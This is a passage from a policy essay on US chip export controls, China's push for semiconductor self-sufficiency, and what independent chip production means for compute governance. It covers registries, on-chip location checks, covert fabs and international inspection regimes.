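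This supports the first step of the substitution argument, because controls push more Chinese buyers to look for new suppliers than the law requires. The study can't show how good the replacements were or how many of them were Chinese. It also covers controls on many technologies besides chips.

*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and Virananda, 2025) compares industries that use a lot of rare earths with industries that use few, before and after China restricted exports of the metals around 2010. Outside China, patenting and exports grew more in the industries that depended on rare earths. Export restrictions can therefore stimulate innovation that makes them less effective. But those industries could still buy any machine they needed, which Chinese chipmakers can't.

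For a 2025 study, CSIS interviewed American makers of chipmaking tools and found that many were still selling more to China each year because Chinese chipmaking was growing so fast. The companies said their sales would have grown much faster if Chinese fabs had not been deliberately replacing American equipment. They know their customers well, but they were guessing what would have happened without the controls and had a reason to exaggerate the damage.

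### Chips made, computing power and the gap

Critics of export controls tend to cite the number of chips China makes, while defenders cite the total AI computing power it can use or its distance from the frontier. The controls can lead China to make more chips while reducing the computing power it can use and leaving it further behind the frontier.

The following example uses invented figures for the computing power added each year, in arbitrary units. The leading country adds 2.5 times as much each year as it did the year before.

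| | At the start | Two years later, with controls | Two years later, without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Imported, smuggled or rented | 4 | 2 | 29 |
| China's total | 5 | 6 | 31 |
| Leading country's total | 20 | 125 | 125 |
| Leading country's total divided by China's | 4 | 21 | 4 |

In this example, the controls double Chinese production and raise China's self-sufficiency rate from 20% to 67%. They also cut the computing power China adds by four-fifths and widen the gap from a factor of 4 to a factor of 21.

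The critics argue that faster growth at home will eventually make up for this. Suppose that with controls Chinese production grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, while China's total without controls would have grown by a factor of 2.5. Chinese production would then take another six years to reach that total, and it would never do so if it also grew by a factor of only 2.5.

Beijing made the same trade-off in practice when it held back the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. It protected demand for Huawei's chips but gave up computing power equal to about two-thirds of the total from all the accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. This estimate treats an H200 as equal to an H100, because the two have about the same rated speed.

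China's total is the hardest of the three outcomes to measure, because much of it comes from chips that Chinese sales figures leave out. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad.

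The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. If only a quarter of the lower figure, or $11 billion, would have been spent on accelerators for Chinese companies to use, it would have bought about 900,000 H100-equivalents at the prices Epoch AI assumes. That is roughly as much as Huawei's whole output in 2026.

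The same lag in years can mean a different gap in speed, depending on how quickly the best chips improve. If they improve by 41% a year, a four-year lag makes the leader's chips four times as fast, but if they double every year, it makes them 16 times as fast. Huawei could therefore stay three to four years behind Nvidia, as Epoch AI expects, and still fall further behind in speed if chips start improving faster.

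### Evidence that would decide between the views

The controls covered different machines at different times, which would allow a better test of their effect on toolmaking. If the controls are driving the switch to Chinese tools, Chinese toolmakers should gain market share soon after each new rule, mainly in the types of machine it covers. If subsidies are driving it, the gains should match the timing and targets of the funding. The test would need purchase records for each type of machine, separated by process node, so that a furnace for 28nm chips didn't count as progress at 7nm.

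The three-month halt in H20 sales in 2025 could provide another test. Chips take too long to make for Huawei to have raised output much in that time, but its customers could have ordered more. If monthly orders rose during the halt and stayed high afterwards, that would support the critics. If they fell back when the H20 returned, that would suggest Chinese companies still buy foreign chips when their government lets them.

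The November rule may produce better figures for China's total computing power. It requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Those records could show how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and whether they switch to Huawei's chips or make do with less when they lose that access.

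The critics' claim that export controls speed up self-sufficiency in the long run will take longer to test. It would be much stronger if Chinese fabs began mass-producing competitive accelerators with Chinese lithography machines and Chinese HBM before about 2030. If output instead stalled as the stockpiled memory ran out and the ASML machines wore out, the controls would have slowed self-sufficiency more than they encouraged it.

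## What independent chip production does to compute governance

Export controls and several other forms of compute governance assume that only a few companies make the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case for governing AI through its hardware. It concludes that computing power is easier to govern than the other things an AI developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

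One reason is that large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and needs a building that satellites can photograph. Chips are also excludable, meaning that their holder can stop others from using them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and measure their speed, and they come from very few suppliers.

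Having few suppliers makes compute's other properties more useful for governance. A government that knows every factory can count chips as they leave, which is much easier than searching the world's data centres for them later. Self-sufficiency changes this property most. An accelerator made in China needs at least as much electricity as one made in Taiwan and is just as easy to count, but no foreign supplier can report where it went or refuse to make it.

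### Which tools need few suppliers

| Tool | What it needs from the supply chain | If a country makes its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | every good supplier refuses to sell | they no longer stop its supply |
| Production counts | inspectors know every plant and can enter it | they need that country's consent |
| Chip registry | makers record each chip before selling it | it misses chips the country doesn't report |
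| Built-in location or usage checks | designers and manufacturers include them | the country can leave them out |
| Reports of large training runs, checks on cloud customers | nothing, if the data centre obeys the law | they work as before at home |

Export controls work best when several stages of production each have only one supplier. The Netherlands could stop the supply of new EUV machines on its own, and Taiwan could do the same for most of the world's accelerators. When suppliers are interchangeable, any one of them can undermine the controls by continuing to sell.

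A registry tracks each chip from the factory to the data centre and eventually to the scrapyard, which makes smuggling fairly easy to catch. If smugglers have taken 1% of the registered chips, an auditor who checks 300 registered chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since $1 - 0.99^{300} = 0.95$. But checking registered chips won't uncover chips that their makers never registered. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips", after privately made guns without serial numbers. In 2024 they thought it would be extremely difficult to build a plant that could make ghost chips anywhere near the state of the art.

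Built-in checks depend even more on the maker. To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time $t$, the chip can't be further away than

$d = \frac{ct}{2}$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 such mechanisms, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method is cheap because the H100 already has secure hardware that could hold the key. A country that designs its own chips can give its inspectors the keys, keep them to itself or not have any.

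Under one usage-check scheme that Ansari describes, a chip needs a digital licence that expires, and it drops to 1% of its normal speed if the licence isn't renewed. Whoever issues the licences could therefore effectively disable a smuggled chip or a customer's entire data centre.

Governance tools that apply to data centres hardly depend on who made the chips. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the threshold is the same whether they ran on Nvidia or Huawei hardware. Self-sufficiency therefore leaves a government's power over AI at home largely intact, but reduces other governments' power to limit AI in that country without its agreement.

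### The case for keeping supply concentrated

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the present supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction and favours an international halt to frontier development. The paper argues more narrowly that governments should keep the option of restraining AI in case they later decide they need it.

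The regime Barnett has in mind would have several parts:

- States ban training runs above a set amount of computing.
- They move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres.
- Monitoring equipment checks that nobody uses those chips for banned training.
- Inspectors track chip production, so that new chips go only to monitored data centres.
- States restrict research that would let developers get around the limit, such as better ways to train on scattered chips.
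- Each state lets the others verify all this.

Existing AI systems could keep running under the regime, which focuses on training because that is when a developer needs the most chips. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators, whereas a handful can run the finished model. Its weights, the numbers that make up the model, may take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

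Barnett builds on a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, monitoring would start at fabrication, and any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would need approval to sell chipmaking equipment, even to one another. The treaty's council could also cap the world's yearly output, so that no member could build enough capacity to abandon the agreement and race ahead.

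Researchers who have studied verification are fairly optimistic that chip factories can be monitored. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, suggests using satellite images and electricity records to confirm that a factory has shut down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates factory inspections as highly feasible and possible within a year, using resident inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits. But nobody has tried this kind of inspection, and chipmakers guard their methods closely. Barnett considers tracking new production considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

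In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares chips with nuclear technology. Each good that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield therefore proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members would sell advanced chips in quantity only to countries that regulate frontier AI and accept international monitoring. A basic registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

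Belfield expects the concentration to last for the foreseeable future, because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build and competitors have failed to break it despite the potential for high profits. The cost estimates for self-sufficiency and China's trouble with lithography and memory support this. But a registry of those six companies would already miss the accelerators that SMIC makes for Huawei.

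The nuclear comparison also suggests, though Belfield doesn't stress it, that chip controls could still be worth having with a few more suppliers than there are now, if controls on nuclear goods have been worth having with up to 59 manufacturers. More chips would probably get past the controls, as nuclear goods did when Pakistan and North Korea built bombs.

How much concentration remains depends on whether one measures market share or the number of chips. China's output without foreign memory is only about 2% of Nvidia's. But China's whole output equals about 500,000 H100s a year, five times the top of Barnett's range for a frontier training run, and even the part made with Chinese HBM exceeds that range.

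Compute governance can have two aims, and independent chip production affects them differently. The first is to stop a country from matching the best AI systems. This depends on the country's share of the world's compute, so the concentration of chip production is still very useful. Belfield suggests that a frontier run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, whereas the optimistic forecast for Huawei's output that year is 12 to 18 million. The second aim is to stop anyone from training a model above some fixed level of danger, which depends on the number of chips outside the governance system. A country can make enough chips to train such a model even as it falls further behind the frontier.

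Barnett's advice doesn't rule out reshoring, since at a minimum it would let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with later inspections, which would presumably include Arizona and Dresden. A TSMC plant there gives inspectors another site to visit but doesn't create another independent supplier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) can therefore recommend both making AI chips in the United States, to protect against a crisis in Taiwan, and tracking chips to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. The two goals are compatible for a country that already controls much of the supply chain. If every government took the same advice and built a complete supply chain, there would soon be no concentrated supply to track.

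### One undeclared plant

A small factory outside the system could undo much of this. Its yearly output is

$N = 12 \, W n Y$

where $W$ is the number of wafers it processes a month, $n$ the number of chips that fit on a wafer and $Y$ the yield. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 wafers a month, each with room for about 60 large chips, and half of the chips work. It makes 360,000 accelerators a year, enough for between 3 and 36 training runs of the size Barnett gives. (The inputs are assumptions, chosen as round numbers.)

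This plant is tiny by industry standards. SMIC's forecast capacity for advanced chips in 2026 is 60 times as large. The plant would make about 6% as many accelerators as Nvidia is expected to produce that year, so nobody could detect it from estimates of world production that are off by a factor of 1.5. Poor yields wouldn't make it harmless, because even at 12%, the yield that SMIC's assumed defect rate implies for very large chips, it would make 86,000 accelerators a year.

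Building a chip plant in secret would be hard, however. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that covert plants can't make frontier AI chips today, because the plants would be too large and complex to hide. The owner would need lithography machines, whose makers know where they delivered them. If each chip needed six stacks of HBM, the plant would use more than two million stacks a year. Once installed, the chips would draw about 460 megawatts if each used as much power as an H100, though the owner could divide them among 20 sites of 23 megawatts each.

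Self-sufficiency removes some of the obstacles to secret chip production. A country that makes its own lithography machines and HBM can supply a secret plant without leaving any record abroad. Inspectors would then have to monitor each stage of production that the country has brought home. They would need to count the machines as well as the chips, which means visiting the toolmakers and probably their suppliers.

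The operator of a declared plant could also divert chips without a hidden building, by under-reporting the plant's yield. If the plant processes 10,000 wafers a month and the reported yield is 5 percentage points below the true one, the operator can divert the same 360,000 chips a year. Sastry and colleagues suggest putting monitoring instruments on the production machines and checking purchases of materials. These checks would catch extra wafers but not a false yield, since the number of wafers would be correct. To catch a false yield, inspectors would have to watch the testing of finished chips and the destruction of the failures.

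Smaller plants also become dangerous over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The table starts from 100,000 chips and uses the slowest of these rates. It assumes the number of chips needed falls in proportion to the computing needed, and that the plant has a year to make them.

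| Years from now | Chips needed for a model as capable as today's best | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 278 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 93 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 31 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 10 |

A pilot line in a research institute can process ten wafers a month, which is partly why Barnett's regime restricts research. *How to Catch a GPU* agrees that covert plants become feasible as the limit on training falls, but argues that a cluster of a few thousand chips is easier to hide than the plant that made them. If so, hidden data centres will defeat the regime before hidden plants do, and preserving a concentrated supply chain can only delay its defeat.

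### Who would accept such a system

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any further control on chips, including built-in checks, gives America's rivals another reason to develop their own. Ball thinks they will inevitably succeed, and that compute governance will then stop working as a tool of foreign policy. Sastry and colleagues raise the same possibility, but only as a risk.

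How fast the controls have pushed China towards self-sufficiency is disputed, but the objection has some merit even if the effect is small. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in usage checks would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2026, the checks would therefore be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034. By then, the United States and its allies may no longer be the only source of advanced chips. Rivals who learn of the checks years before chips carry them might start switching to other suppliers or making their own chips well before the checks are of any use.

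Ball also objects to the domestic use of built-in checks, arguing that they would be at best a government-mandated security hole and at worst a way to spy on all AI computing. Ball compares them to the wiretap access required by law in American telephone networks, which Chinese hackers used as one way in. This objection applies much more to licences and usage monitoring than to a registry or a count of chips leaving the factory, neither of which puts anything in the chip.

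Other countries object to the power that concentrated supply gives the United States. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes this as "asymmetric interdependence", in which everyone relies on others but some can do far more damage by withdrawing. It favours shared arrangements with trusted partners over self-sufficiency. Ansari thinks countries that import chips will resist remote switch-offs most. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can report a violation but can't turn off a reactor. Belfield concedes that a Secure Chips Agreement would invite the complaint often made about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it permanently divides countries into those allowed a technology and those that must ask for it.

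The United States might also use its position for something other than safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide, and rates the risks of war, of losing control of AI and of permanent authoritarian rule as high. A supply chain that the United States can close to others would make both this project and an international halt easier.

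One remedy, proposed by some designers of built-in checks, is to require approval from most or all of a group of governments before a chip can run certain work. This would reassure importers only if they believed the chip had no secret key that could bypass the approval. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests that international inspectors examine the designs and test randomly chosen chips against them.

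A different line of argument holds that self-sufficiency could make agreement easier, because two powers that can't cut each other off have only negotiation left. Suppose a country accepts inspection when

$V + B > R$

where $V$ is the value of the foreign chips it would lose by refusing, $B$ is what it gains when its rival accepts the same limits, and $R$ is the cost of the inspections and limits to itself. Let $R$ be 3. A country that depends on imports might have a $V$ of 10 and accept even if the supplier offers no limits of its own. If it then builds its own industry, $V$ might fall to 1, and the supplier can get its consent only by offering limits that are worth more than 2 to it.

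Self-sufficiency ends one-sided deals but still allows mutual ones. Whether this improves safety depends on how the supplier would have used a one-sided deal. A dependent country's acceptance of such a deal is also less secure than it looks, because the country has a strong reason to escape its dependence by developing chips in secret.

Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for rivals inspecting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear forces although neither trusted the other or depended on it for missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But chips are much easier to smuggle out of a factory than missiles, since ten thousand unmounted accelerators would fit in a van.

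The history also shows that self-sufficient rivals can take a long time to agree. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to inspections on Soviet territory held up arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. Dependent countries have often accepted inspection. Most members of the NPT have no nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Cold War arms control therefore supports the claim that self-sufficient rivals can agree, but not the claim that they agree more readily than dependent countries do.

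### One supply chain, two blocs or many producers

The effect of self-sufficiency on governance depends on how many countries achieve it. In the simplest case, all countries continue to share one supply chain. In the second, China and an American-led group each have a complete supply chain. In the third, ten or more countries can make advanced accelerators.

| | One shared supply chain | Two blocs | Many producers |
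|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse supply | any government that controls a chokepoint | neither bloc to the other; both together to everyone else | only all the producers together |
| Plants to inspect | a few dozen, mostly in the United States and allied countries | somewhat more, with many of them in China | perhaps a hundred |
| Whose consent built-in checks require | the United States and a few partners | both blocs | every producer |

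In 2026 the world is still closer to a shared supply chain, because even SMIC depends on ASML's machines. But it already has some features of two blocs, because China can make a limited number of accelerators and foreign governments can't easily stop it.

If two blocs supply chips, a third country that doesn't like one bloc's conditions can buy from the other. If American chips come with location checks and Chinese ones don't, some buyers will choose the Chinese ones even if they are slower. Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers by regulating them less, and competition between two suppliers would make such havens easier to set up. The blocs could still agree on common conditions, as nuclear exporters on both sides of the Cold War did in the 1970s.

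Getting every chip producer to refuse a dangerous customer is much harder when there are many producers. If each is 90% likely to refuse and they decide independently, the chance that all $n$ refuse is $0.9^n$, which is 81% for two producers, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty. Barnett likewise expects restraint to become harder if power and AI development spread among more countries, because an agreement between the United States and China could no longer bring in everyone else.

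Inspecting chip plants would be affordable even if many countries built their own. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips more advanced than 14nm. If fifteen countries each had three fabs, two memory plants and two packaging plants, there would be 105 sites. Keeping 20 resident inspectors at each site, at $250,000 a year per inspector, would cost about $525 million a year, less than 3% of the cost of building one advanced fab. Getting fifteen governments to let the inspectors in would be harder than paying for them.

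Having many producers is also the least likely outcome for leading accelerators, because small producers that can't learn from foreign ones have much higher costs. More countries can afford older processes, and the chips these produce may be enough to pass a fixed limit if training keeps getting more efficient.

An agreement between blocs could keep some of the advantages of a shared supply chain after the chain has split. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls for pausing AI development, including a worldwide registry and limits on production, each aimed at a chokepoint in the supply chain. Most of those chokepoints would still exist inside each bloc, but a foreign government could reach them only through the bloc's own government. A registry run jointly by two blocs could work almost as well as one for a shared chain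 if each side could check the other's factories.

### Licensing a company's own plant

A plant like Terafab makes a company, but not a country, more independent. Because it would operate under American law, it raises the question of what the government should require, through domestic licensing, of a company that makes chips for its own use.

Usually, different companies make, sell and use AI chips, and a regulator can compare their records. TSMC knows how many chips it made for Nvidia, and Nvidia knows how many it sold to each cloud company. A company that designs, makes, packages and uses its own accelerators has no outside customer whose records could expose an error, so the government or an independent auditor would have to count the chips.

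A company with its own chip plant would also escape one of Belfield's proposed penalties, which would let governments deny large numbers of advanced chips to developers that refuse oversight of their frontier training. Nvidia can stop deliveries to a customer that breaks the rules, but a company that makes its own chips does not rely on deliveries. Governments would have to impose the oversight condition through the plant's operating licence or on the data centres that use the chips.

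A licence could require the plant to register every working accelerator, destroy the failed ones under supervision and report each transfer to a data centre, including transfers within the same company. None of this needs a switch or monitor inside the chip, so it would avoid Ball's main objection. Car and robot processors could be exempt unless someone could combine them into a large training cluster.

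These rules would be easier to write before the plant opened, while the company still needed permits and machines. Once a government relied on the plant for a large part of its domestic chip supply, a threat to shut it down would be much less credible. If SpaceX puts data centres in orbit, inspectors won't be able to visit them, so the factory or the launch site would be the last place to count the chips.
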